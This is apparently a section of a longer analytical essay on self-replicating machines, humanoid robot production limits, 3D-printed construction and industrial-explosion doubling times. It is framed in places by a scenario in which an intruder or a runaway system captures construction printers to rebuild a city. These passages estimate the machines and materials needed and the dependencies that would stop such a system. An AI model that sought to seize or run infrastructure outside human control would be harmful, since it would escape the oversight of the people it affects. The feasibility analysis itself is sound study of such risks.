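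Instead, the group made a rough estimate of a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. It argued that casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could probably make most of them, based on a general list that included bolts, springs, shafts and pipes. The argument is reasonable for bolts, but the list doesn't include chips, which the group dealt with separately.

Later designs differ in how much they import. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) held that a space probe could in theory replicate all of its systems. But for practical reasons they proposed that it make only its mechanical components and bring chips, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and wiring from Earth. This split between made and imported parts is close to that of a RepRap.

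Ellery (2016), in *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, set a stricter standard. Closure must come close to 100 per cent, and the system must make each part and the tools for making it. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery proposed a lunar system that would recycle all its chemicals and reach full physical closure if material from asteroids supplemented the lunar soil. Each mature factory module would have a mass of 20 tonnes, a fifth that of NASA's seed, and need 2 megawatts of electricity from nuclear fission. It would achieve closure by favouring simple technology over sophisticated alternatives.

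### A machine or an economy

As evidence that full closure is possible, Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer Friedman, who observed that all the factories in the United States, taken together, can clearly produce more factories, "or where else did they come from?" The argument is stronger for the whole world, since countries buy machinery from one another.

Freitas and Merkle also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and turned out finished cars. They credit it with nearly 100 per cent closure in making cars. But closure in their main sense would require the complex to make another River Rouge, including its furnaces and machine tools, not just cars. Even for cars, Ford depended on rubber plantations in Brazil.

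One objection to using a national economy as proof is that it includes people, who must have children for the system to last. Freitas and Merkle reply that medicine might one day abolish ageing, so the same people could run the factories indefinitely. They also argue that a manufacturing system that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it.

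The second reply is correct by definition and makes the first unnecessary. But the economy is still not a good model for a runaway machine, because the people in an economy can refuse to work. The example shows that a very large system can achieve closure of matter and energy when people supply much of the labour and information. A replicator of that kind is an economy, with millions of machines in many places, so an intruder who takes over a city's construction printers controls very little of it.

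The smallest closed set of machines must lie between a single printer and the world's industry. In a separate paper on the lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary (1981) wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". They explained that it is hard to estimate because each machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, some of which may require yet more machines.

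Suppose that a design starts with *p* kinds of part, and that making each kind requires on average *m* further kinds that are not yet on the list. As long as *m* is less than 1, the complete list has

*p* + *pm* + *pm*² + … = *p* / (1 − *m*)

kinds of part. With 1,000 kinds at the start, the complete list has 2,000 if *m* is 0.5, 10,000 if *m* is 0.9, and 100,000 if *m* is 0.99. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. A small error in *m* can therefore make the difference between a large workshop and an entire industrial region.

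The NASA report includes an argument by two engineers, von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, that the list must end. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, so a finite number of machines can make them. The argument is correct, but that finite set could be as large as the world's industry. To make it small, designers would have to reduce *m*, for example by using the same motor everywhere or by making a part with a machine the system already has. Ellery considers standardisation essential for this reason.

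Standardisation helps less with chips, because a system that uses only one kind of chip still needs nearly all the equipment of a chip plant. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighing several tons contains a few ounces of chips, a ratio of about 35,000 to 1. A system that buys its chips needs those few ounces from outside, while one that makes them must also make the tons of machinery and every part and chemical the machinery needs. Friedman concluded that microelectronics therefore tops everyone's list of vitamins, the parts a self-copying system gets from outside.

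Freitas and Merkle accept this conclusion for large machines but not for microscopic ones. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has only about 50 parts, so an arm that made its own parts would have a ratio of about 50 to 1. Freitas and Merkle estimate that such an arm, which nobody has built, could process its own mass of material in about four seconds.

Someone designing a large self-replicator could use cruder chips, which a smaller and simpler plant might be able to make, but its computers would be slower and bulkier. The robots that companies want to build use increasingly powerful chips instead. Tesla plans to put its new AI5 chip in its humanoid robot, Optimus, in about April 2027, and *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that it has roughly ten times the computing power of the previous chip. The more a robot relies on such a chip to see and handle things, the harder it becomes to replace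 the chip with one that a small closed system could make.

### What limits robot production in 2026

The scarcest part in an automated industry may be much more ordinary than a chip. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, Denain and Rivière analyzed which components would run out first if demand for robots suddenly rose. They estimated that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, then divided the world's annual output of each component by the number that one robot needs.

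Most components are plentiful. Bearings are on the list of "vitamins" for a lunar factory, the parts it would have to bring in, but they would not hold back a robot industry on Earth because the world makes tens of billions of them a year. The supply of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors for about 4.5 million.

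The tightest limit came from precision reducers. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that converts fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, of which a humanoid needs four, so the limit is the same.

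The real limit is lower than 500,000 robots a year, because the calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, and other machines need them too. Denain and Rivière note that Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and that if much of the industry adopted similar hands, demand for reducers per robot could triple or more. Tripled demand would lower the limit to about 170,000 robots a year.

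Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres, and their factories do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think it is reasonable to expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand rose sharply, they think a ten- to thirtyfold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

The reducer is a real example of a part that, like the controller, arrives at a fixed rate. If humanoids could do all the assembly work but nobody built more reducer factories, the stock of robots would grow by at most 500,000 a year, however many robots were available to help. Growth could become exponential again only if the robots also expanded production of reducers, and then of whatever component ran short next. Denain and Rivière mostly leave this kind of feedback out of their estimates.

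Production has risen quickly since then but is still far below the ceiling. Yu reports that manufacturers shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than they made in all of 2025 (*Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, 2026). Chinese companies accounted for over 97 per cent of shipments in that half-year (TechNode, *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments*, 2026). The largest of them, AgiBot, shipped 9,700 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

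Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), citing the market researcher Counterpoint, reports that more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter, taking the year's total past 38,000. It adds that robots serving customers in parks, shops and public places accounted for most of the growth. So few of the additional robots went to work making other robots. A full year at the third-quarter rate would be about 64,000 humanoids, roughly an eighth of the number that existing reducer production could support.

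A TechRadar headline from 24 October 2026 appears to contradict all this. The full headline of *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids* also reports that Optimus production "ramps up to hit 20,000 robots a week". At that rate, Tesla would make just over a million robots a year, twice Epoch's ceiling, and would make more humanoids in two weeks than the whole world shipped in the first nine months of 2026.

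The figure of 20,000 a week is a target. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports from Tesla's earnings call that the company had begun early production at its plant in Fremont, California, and had installed most of a line designed to make a million robots a year. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the line would need at least a year to reach that rate.

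易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla's quarterly report gave no figure for actual output. Schurman's *Tesla Targets 1,000 Optimus Robots Produced Weekly In Rapid Production Ramp-Up* (2026) gives a nearer goal of 1,000 robots a week. That would be about four-fifths of what all the world's manufacturers shipped in an average week of the third quarter.

Some of Tesla's difficulties with its Optimus robot come from the parts. Lambert reports that the hand is still one of the most difficult pieces of hardware and that engineers have doubts about the reliability of the robot's custom gears. Musk also wants to be sure the robot will not wear out after a month of use. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and 易 reports Musk's view that whichever part is hardest to supply will determine how many robots Tesla can make.

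## Rebuilding a city: materials, machines and time

Rebuilding a city is a job of fixed size, so a captured construction system could do it with existing kinds of machines. It would need enough machines to finish before somebody stopped them, and material delivered as fast as they used it (premise 2).

### How a printer builds a wall

Construction printing starts from a digital model of the building. Software cuts the model into horizontal slices, usually a few centimetres high or less, and works out a toolpath, or nozzle route, for each one. The designers have to settle most details before this point. In DCD's *The Wavehouse*, an architect who worked on a printed data centre in Heidelberg, Germany, explains that changes are hard to make afterwards.

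A crew then sets up the printer, usually a frame called a gantry that spans the building and carries the nozzle along rails. Workers mix cement, sand, small stones, water and additives. A pump pushes the mix through a hose to the nozzle, which lays it down in a continuous strip. The mix has to be liquid enough to pump but stiff enough to hold its shape once it leaves the nozzle.

Each layer also has to carry the layers above it while it is still soft. If fresh concrete of density *ρ* stands *h* metres high, the pressure on the bottom layer is *ρgh*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the bottom layer gains strength at a steady rate *A*, the wall can rise no faster than about

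*v* = *A* / (*ρg*)

A wall printed with a mix that weighs 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre and gains 200 pascals of strength a minute can rise about 55 centimetres an hour, however powerful the pump is. This estimate ignores the strength the mix has when it leaves the nozzle and the risk that a thin wall will buckle. The limit rarely matters on a large building, because the nozzle takes a long time to return to the same spot, but on a small one the printer may have to wait for the mix to stiffen.

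Concrete resists crushing well but cracks easily when stretched or bent, so most walls need reinforcement. The Heidelberg walls consist of two printed skins held together by steel rods, with more concrete in the gap. At ViliaSprint², a block of flats in Bezannes, France, the builders put synthetic fibres in the mix and used precast slabs for the floors, according to BFT International's *ViliaSprint²*.

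| Step | What machines do in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software slices the model and plots the toolpath | Design the building and check that it will stand |
| Ground work | Some excavators dig with no operator in the cab | Set the digging plan, lay foundations and pipes |
| Mixing and pumping | Mixers and pumps supply the nozzle | Load materials, adjust the mix, clear blockages |
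| Printing | The printer moves the nozzle and lays the concrete | Set up the printer, watch it and correct it |
| Reinforcement and floors | The pump delivers any fibres with the mix | Place steel and floor slabs |
| Roof, wiring, plumbing, finishes | A robot painted the interior at Heidelberg | Nearly everything else |

In *BOD3*, the Danish company COBOD, which makes the most widely reported printers, recommends a crew of four for its latest model. One person operates the printer, another looks after the material, and each has an assistant. The crew can control the printer from any device with a web browser and watch the nozzle through cameras.

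### Printed buildings in 2025 and 2026

Students began moving into Skovsporet, a village of 36 flats in Holstebro, Denmark, in early September 2026 (Quirke, 2026, *How we built Europe's largest printed housing project*). The same crew of three printed the walls of all six buildings with one printer, according to COBOD's *Europe's Largest 3D Printed Project Completed Below Denmark's Social Housing Cost Cap*. The crew got much faster with practice, taking several weeks to print the first building and five days to print the last (COBOD, 2025).

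The crew had finished printing by October 2025, but a lot of work remained. SAGA Space Architects' progress report *Skovsporet* describes workers then installing the roofs and starting on the interior walls, services and finishes. The firm's *From prototypes to Europe’s largest 3D-printed housing project* gives a total construction time of 12 months.

Printing was also a small part of the cost. Three people printed the last building in five days, which comes to €7,500 at an assumed €500 per person per day. The building has 275 square metres of floor, so at the project's average of €1,880 per square metre it cost about €517,000. The printing crew's wages were therefore about 1.5 per cent of the total, leaving aside set-up and the slower early buildings. A printer that needed no crew would make the building hardly any cheaper, and people would still have to do most of the work.

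ViliaSprint², a printed building with 12 flats on three floors, allows a more careful comparison because the developer put up a nearly identical building beside it by conventional methods. Printing took 34 days of the 12-month project and needed three operators, while the conventional shell needed six workers. The project finished three months sooner than it would have by conventional methods but cost about 30 per cent more, mainly because of research and certification.

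COBOD estimates in *Europe’s Largest 3D Printed Apartment Building Completed Three Months Faster* that layers 5 centimetres high, 2.5 times the height used, would have cut printing from 34 days to 14. That is 34 divided by 2.5, so it assumes that thicker layers would also shorten the time spent moving the gantry and waiting for floor slabs. Even if the estimate is right, thicker layers would have saved 20 days on a year-long project.

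Researchers disagree about how much time printing saves. *How productive is 3D concrete printing?* (Placzek, Dahlberg and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies, 13 of which reported time savings of between 6 and 88 per cent. Only three of the 21 used measurements for both printing and the conventional method. One study estimated that printing only the walls cuts working hours by 28 per cent, and that printing every component could cut them by 62 per cent.

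Another study in the review modelled a twelve-storey building. One robot took 40 per cent longer than conventional construction, while three robots cut the time by up to 80 per cent. Dividing the single robot's work perfectly among three would cut the conventional time by only 53 per cent, so the 80 per cent figure must also reflect some other change in the method.

Most printed buildings are still small and low. *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent* (Quirke, 2026) describes the first printed house that Sacramento, California, has permitted. In October 2026 the largest printed building in the world was a horse barn in Florida, with about 940 square metres of floor and a height of 4 metres (Goulding, 2026, *Why the World's Largest 3D Printed Building Is a Horse Barn*).

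Much larger projects are planned. UCC Holding, a contractor in Qatar, ordered two printers, each 50 metres long, for two schools with a combined floor area of 40,000 square metres. A German contractor has tried a printer that places concrete from a 26-metre boom instead of a gantry. According to Construction Briefing, the contractor estimates that it can print the walls of an entire top floor in four days, half the time masonry would take.

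Automation is also moving from small machines to heavy ones. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, notes that small machines for repetitive tasks had the most success for years, but this is beginning to change. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company, adds sensors and a computer to excavators that contractors already own. It began paid digging with no operator in the cab in mid-August 2026, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Obando (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*, lists the contractors Sundt and Zachry as customers.

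A site manager still sets the initial plan for these excavators. But the company says it can convert an excavator within a day, while a new COBOD printer takes about five months from order to independent operation. The world already has a great many excavators, so the number of automated ones could rise much faster than the number of printers.

### Building with blocks

Concrete is heavy and takes time to harden, so some researchers want robots to build with light, dry blocks. *Hierarchical Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Kyaw and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system from MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms, whose self-copying robots were discussed earlier. Its basic unit is an open lattice cell 65 millimetres across. The largest blocks contain 16 cells and are about 26 centimetres long and 13 centimetres wide and high.

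The robot is one of the group's inchworms, which drop blocks into place and step on them. It can carry three blocks on one leg. The robot does not have to be precise, because the lattice guides each block into position even if it lands up to half a cell off.

A central computer divides a digital model into cells, groups them into the largest blocks that will fit, works out the order of assembly and sends movement commands to the robot over Wi-Fi. If a joint ends up in the wrong position, the robot returns to its last correct position and tries again slowly.

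One robot built a cube of 64 cells from four blocks. Earlier systems, which placed one cell at a time, would have needed 64 placements. Two robots then built a small bench that held two people. They first had to build staircases to reach the seat, and had to place two blocks of the backrest at the same time to avoid colliding.

Smith and colleagues measured a speed of 4,394,000 cubic millimetres a minute, or one 16-cell block a minute, for one robot carrying two blocks at a time. That is 1.6 times as fast as the best earlier system they compared it with. The lattice weighs about 82 kilograms per cubic metre, so a robot places about 22 kilograms an hour. It would take 46 of these robots to match the weight laid by a printer that places a tonne of concrete an hour, although a single robot is more than half as fast as that printer by volume.

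The comparison makes the robot look more capable than it is, because the team had to make all the blocks in advance and feed them to it by hand. They printed the blocks in plastic on ordinary 3D printers. Each 16-cell block weighs about 360 grams, so printing one at a typical 100 grams an hour would take 3.6 hours. One robot placing a block a minute would need about 215 such printers to keep it supplied.

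The team plans to switch to blocks that factories can mass-produce, partly because printed plastic is too weak in some directions for many practical uses. The team tested the robot's speed on small structures, where it never had to walk far. In a simulation of building a cube about a metre wide, adding robots shortened the job less than proportionally, because each robot built its own staircase.

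A follow-up paper, *Reconfigurable Structural Robotic Assembly* (Kyaw, Smith and colleagues, 2026), describes a chair, a bench, a table and a door frame. The table held more than 200 kilograms. Two mobile robots assembled the door frame flat on the floor, and people helped to lift it upright. The team later took the frame apart and used its blocks for a table. This work is on the scale of furniture rather than a city, but reusable blocks would matter a great deal to a system short of material.

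### One city in tonnes

*Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass* (Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the world's buildings, roads and other manufactured things weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes. That is roughly 140 tonnes per person, or 140 million tonnes for a city of a million people. The average includes dams and country roads, so it may be far off for any particular city, but it gives the right scale.

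If *M* is the mass to put in place, *r* is the number of tonnes a machine places in an hour and *H* is the number of hours it works, the number of machines needed is

*N* = *M* / (*r* × *H*)

If each printer laid one tonne an hour for 8,000 hours, rebuilding the city in a year would take 17,500 printers. This rate is realistic. A printed house in Milan weighed about 50 tonnes, and its 35 wall modules took 48 hours to make, according to the New European Bauhaus Prizes site.

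The Heidelberg data centre provides a better measurement. Its printer laid about 450 tonnes in about 172 hours, or 2.6 tonnes an hour, but it printed on 30 days over about 20 weeks. COBOD's *BOD2 3D Construction Printer* (2022) lists a maximum flow of 7.2 cubic metres an hour, or about 16 tonnes, for the same model.

| Assumed pace of each printer | Tonnes a year | Printers for a one-year rebuild |
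|---|---|---|
| Maximum rated flow, 8,000 hours | 128,000 | 1,100 |
| Heidelberg's hourly rate, 8,000 hours | 21,000 | 6,700 |
| One tonne an hour, 8,000 hours | 8,000 | 17,500 |
| Heidelberg's output per printing day, every day | 5,500 | 26,000 |
| Heidelberg's output over the whole 20 weeks | 1,170 | 120,000 |

The highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, mostly because some printers work more steadily than others. The Heidelberg project was an experiment, so a practised crew would do much better than the bottom row. COBOD says it has more than 90 printers in use worldwide. If an intruder captured 90 of them, brought them to one city and ran them at a tonne an hour, the rebuild would take 194 years.

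However, much of the 140 tonnes per person is sand and gravel under roads and buildings, which ordinary excavators handle far faster than printers. At 100 tonnes an hour each, a modest rate for a machine with a one-cubic-metre bucket, 175 excavators could move 140 million tonnes in a year.

The printed part is much smaller. The Milan house weighed half a tonne per square metre of floor, and the printed concrete at Heidelberg came to three-quarters of a tonne. If each resident has 40 square metres of home, printed walls for the whole city would weigh 20 to 30 million tonnes, at most about a fifth of the total.

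Skovsporet can be used to check this without relying on weight. Its last building, at 275 square metres, took five working days, or 55 square metres a day. At that pace, about 2,900 printers working 250 days a year could print the walls of a million people's homes in one year. They would need 8,700 crew members, which is not many for a city of that size. The city would be a single storey high, so it would take up a lot of land.

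The number of machines is therefore large but not absurd. Getting the material would be harder. Elhacham and colleagues estimate that human-made mass grows by about 30 billion tonnes a year, or roughly 4 tonnes per person. Rebuilding a city in a year would use about 35 years' worth of material at that rate. If the city's suppliers held enough stock for a normal month, the machines would use it up in less than a day.

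Deliveries would come to about 19,000 lorries a day, each carrying 20 tonnes, or one every four and a half seconds, day and night. If unloading took ten minutes, about 130 lorries would be unloading at any moment. A motorway lane could probably carry that many deliveries if the lorries were evenly spaced, but rubble from the old city would also have to be removed. If it weighed as much as the new materials, the traffic would double to 38,000 loads a day.

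Reusing the rubble as crushed material would avoid much of this haulage. Laboratories have printed test walls from concrete in which crushed demolition waste replaces all the natural sand, although the waste absorbs water and makes the mix stiffen sooner. The table assumes that rubble could supply 70 per cent of the material. For the lightest version of the job, it also assumes that each resident needs 20 square metres of new façade 10 centimetres thick and 30 square metres of road surface 5 centimetres thick, which together weigh 8 tonnes.

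| Version of the job | Material to place, million tonnes | Machines at one tonne an hour | Lorryloads coming in each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with new material | 140 | 17,500 | 19,000 |
| Replace everything, with 70 per cent from rubble | 140 | 17,500 | 5,800 |
| Print new walls for every home | 25 | 3,100 | 3,400 |
| Change only façades and road surfaces | 8 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

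Reusing rubble cuts incoming loads by more than two-thirds, but it doesn't reduce the number of machines needed to build the city, because they still have to place the same weight. It also requires crushers and sorting. Changing only the surfaces cuts both the loads and the number of machines by about 94 per cent, and residents might still find the city unrecognisable. Resurfacing is by far the most plausible way for a captured system to rebuild a city in a year.

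Rubble cannot replace the cement. Concrete makes up about half of human-made mass, and cement makes up perhaps 12 per cent of ordinary concrete, so a complete rebuild would need about 8.4 million tonnes of cement. The world makes roughly 4 billion tonnes a year, which is more than enough, but this city would need the entire output of several large plants. Those plants heat limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C in kilns, which a fleet of printers could not do.

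Cement would account for about 1,150 of the daily lorryloads. If those deliveries stopped, all concrete work would stop within days at most, even if every site had plenty of crushed rubble. A captured system that did not control the cement plants and lorries would depend on other people to keep supplying it. If the system were running out of control by accident, nobody would have much reason to keep supplying it.

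### Delays that more printers cannot remove

Suppose a building takes *S* days of work that printing cannot speed up, plus *W* days of printing for one machine. With *N* printers sharing the work perfectly, it takes

*T* = *S* + *W* / *N*

Printing took 34 days of the 12-month ViliaSprint² project, which had about 250 working days. Two printers would have cut the total to 233 days and ten to about 219. Adding more printers could not have cut it below 216 days, the time spent on work other than printing.

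Some of the remaining time goes on foundations, which have to be in place before the first layer of wall is laid. If the site already has a building, people or machines also have to disconnect its gas, water and electricity and demolish it. Concrete then needs time to harden, however fast the machines work. Engineers usually rate its strength at 28 days, though walls can often carry a floor or roof sooner.

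Bad weather stops every printer in the area at once. The BOD2 is recommended for use at 5 to 35 °C, and the owner of the Heidelberg data centre found heavy rain made printing harder. Crews on the Qatar schools work at night to avoid the heat, according to Gulf Times' *Building the future one printed layer at a time*. Long pauses also cause problems because fresh concrete bonds less well to a hardened layer.

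The number of repairs grows with the number of machines. If each of 17,500 printers broke down once a month, the city would have more than 500 breakdowns a day. Some would be simple, like a blocked hose, but a pump full of hardening concrete needs attention quickly. None of the machines in these projects can make that kind of repair on another machine.

A captured system would save time by ignoring planning permission and building codes. At Heidelberg, regulators required extra columns inside the hall because the tests needed to approve a design without them would probably have taken several years. But untested structures could be too weak, and a system that built thousands of them might have to rebuild some.

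### The fastest plausible rebuild

The quickest approach would be to make the parts elsewhere and work on every street at once. The modules of the Milan house took two days to print and two weeks to assemble, and a crew later dismantled the house within five days. Factories can print in any weather and stockpile modules before anyone clears a site. But lorries still have to carry the same weight of concrete, and cranes have to put the modules in place.

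Lighter structures help more. The 25 million tonnes of printed walls would fill about 11.4 million cubic metres. The same volume of MIT's lattice would weigh only 0.9 million tonnes, about 27 times less. Deliveries would fall only ninefold, from 3,400 loads a day to about 370, because the blocks are bulky and a long trailer holds about 85 cubic metres.

At their measured speed, about 5,400 of the MIT robots could place that volume in a year. Making the 2.6 billion blocks on desktop printers would take more than a million printers, so somebody would first have to build factories to make the blocks. Walls of open plastic lattice would also let in rain and burn easily.

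If work started on every building at once, the whole city could in principle be finished in the time it takes to complete one, currently about a year for a habitable home. Bare shells would take far less time because they need no wiring, plumbing or windows. The last building at Skovsporet went up in a week, on existing foundations. With stockpiled parts, thousands of machines and uninterrupted deliveries, a city of shells might take a few months.

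## How fast an automated industry could double

The doubling time of a self-copying construction system (premise 3) mostly determines how soon it could spread beyond one city. Nobody has measured this time, because no such system exists. The most careful estimates are for the third version of the scenario, in which robots run a whole industry, from mines to robot factories.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named this kind of growth an industrial explosion in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), and they expect it to come in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold by making workers more productive, organising firms much better and moving many office workers into manual jobs. That gain would happen only once, because industry can't produce more human workers. Next, robots would replace the workers and build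 more robots, so growth would compound. Eventually, machines would shrink towards the molecular scale and copy themselves even faster.

### Capital divided by yearly output

A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion worth of machinery a year could equip a second factory in a year. If it made half as much, it would need two years. The time to make a duplicate is therefore

*T* = *K* / *Y*

where *K* is the value of the buildings and machines, and *Y* is the value the factory adds each year (its output minus what it pays for materials).

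American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so duplicating that capital would take 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. Forethought mislabels both figures as billions and inverts the ratio in its summary table, but its worked examples use the correct ratio.

The 2.1 years would be correct if new machines stood idle until the whole set was complete. If each one starts work at once, the stock grows continuously at a rate of *Y*/*K*, or 48 per cent a year, and doubles in

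ln 2 × *K* / *Y* = 0.69 × 2.1 ≈ 1.4 years

Forethought makes some rough corrections to its two-year figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and robots would have running costs, but automated factories could work day and night. AI managers might also shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate to about a year or less. This last correction makes the most difference but has the least evidence, because it comes from comparing the best workers and firms with average ones.

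The calculation also leaves out wear. If 7 per cent of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 41 per cent and the doubling time would rise from 1.4 to 1.7 years.

### A robot that pays for itself

Forethought's other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and can do any manual job. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. The robot could work three times as many hours and might be twice as productive as an average person, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months.

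Doubling in five months is too fast, mainly because of the factories. The price of a robot today includes only a small charge for the plant that made it, because the owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owners would soon need new factories just as often and would have to recover the cost of each in one year instead of ten, so that part of a robot's cost would rise tenfold. A five-month pace would also mean building factories in weeks, when most now take one to two years.

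Forethought judges that these problems fade at a doubling time of about two years, and raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then allows for AI taking over the engineering and management that might make up half the cost of a robot, and again arrives at about a year or less. But it concludes in its appendix that the first doublings would take "a few years", so one year is the optimistic end of what the note supports.

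Payback times vary widely with the price of the robot. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a $30,000 robot that pays for itself in six weeks by working round the clock in place of somebody paid $30 an hour.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a $100,000 robot that earns $250,000 a year. It adds that outside investors could pay for new robots before the existing ones had paid for themselves. The number of robots would then grow as fast as factories could build them.

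A short payback time is therefore good evidence that people would want to build robots, but poor evidence of how quickly they could build them. The payback time would also lengthen as robots multiplied, because the work of the hundred-millionth robot would not earn what a human earns when labor is scarce.

### Industries that supply one another

Dividing capital by output treats all factories as interchangeable, but a bakery cannot make a lathe. Input-output tables avoid this by recording what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

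John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine with a tape, worked out how to find such an economy's maximum growth rate. A toy economy with two industries, a steelworks and a machine works, shows the idea. Each tonne of machinery in the steelworks makes one tonne of steel a year. Each tonne in the machine works turns two tonnes of steel a year into two tonnes of new machinery, which either industry can use. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

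With 100 tonnes of machinery in the steelworks and 50 in the machine works, the steelworks makes 100 tonnes of steel a year, exactly as much as the machine works can use. The economy's 150 tonnes of machinery grow at a rate of 100 tonnes, or 67 per cent, a year. If new machinery is divided between the two industries in the same proportions, the total doubles in about 1.04 years. No other split can sustain faster growth. With 75 tonnes in each industry, for example, the machine works runs short of steel, and growth starts at 50 per cent a year.

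A badly unbalanced economy takes much longer to double the first time. If the machine works starts with 140 tonnes of machinery and the steelworks with 10, the first doubling takes 2.8 years, even if all the new machinery goes to the steelworks. The second takes only 1.1 years, because the two industries are by then close to the right balance.

For an economy with many industries, the same reasoning gives

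*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

where *x* lists what each industry produces in a year and *g* is the growth rate. For each unit of output, the table *A* gives the goods that an industry uses up, *D* the machinery and buildings that wear out, and *K* those it must have in place. Von Neumann's maximum is the highest *g* that any workable mix of industries can sustain. In the toy economy, a tonne of yearly machine output needs half a tonne of machinery in the machine works and one tonne in the steelworks, so *g* = 1 / (0.5 + 1), which is again 67 per cent.

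Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which track 402 industries. He kept every production method the same but replaced the workers with robots and computers. The resulting economy would double its output roughly every year if it reinvested everything. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, models 398 industries and adds one burden at a time. In the table below, each row includes the burdens in the rows above it.

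| What the model includes | Doubling time if plants keep today's hours, years | Doubling time if plants run day and night, years |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy that need more capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The price of robots and computers makes little difference because they are a small part of the capital. If both cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 1.2 to 2.1 years with today's hours. The last row makes the most difference, and it depends on how much consumption people would give up. In a simpler case, Binder finds that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

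The result does not seem specific to the United States. Assuming free labour and using cruder data, he gets doubling times of 1.8 years for Germany and about one year for France.

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The American economy is more like the toy economy that was short of steel. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix, and construction's share would rise from 5 to nearly 20 per cent.

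Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change and measures the whole economy by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy. If people reinvested half of what they produced and new capital took six months to come into use, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Machinery and metals could double within months, because the country makes little of them compared with what fast growth would require.

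Breaking up existing buildings and equipment for reuse would save a few months at most in this model, in which living standards cannot fall. A runaway system would not have to protect living standards, but it would still gain little growth from breaking up a city, because blocks of flats are poor material for machine tools.

### Factories and wartime surges

People already build some factories in less than the year Binder gives for a doubling. Denain and Rivière found that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, although 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing factory is quicker. Ford refitted a large plant in Louisville for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

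Slow building does not rule out fast growth. Binder puts the average delay between installing materials and using them at about half the construction time, because builders install some materials only shortly before a plant opens. A two-year project therefore ties up its materials for about a year on average. With that delay for buildings and three months for equipment, an economy running day and night would double in 1.2 years instead of 0.9. The 1.2-year figure leaves out consumption and the extra cost of mining.

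Wars provide evidence of how fast output can grow when a government suddenly wants much more of something. Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and during several surges. The last column gives their figures as doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
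| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| American and European artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |

Several of these surges were faster than the growth of Binder's economy, but each was a rise in the output of one product, supported by an existing economy. American car makers switched their factories to military vehicles, so tank output could double in six months without the number of factories doubling. A self-copying industry can grow this way only until it runs out of other industries to convert. Even with the support of an existing economy, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build.

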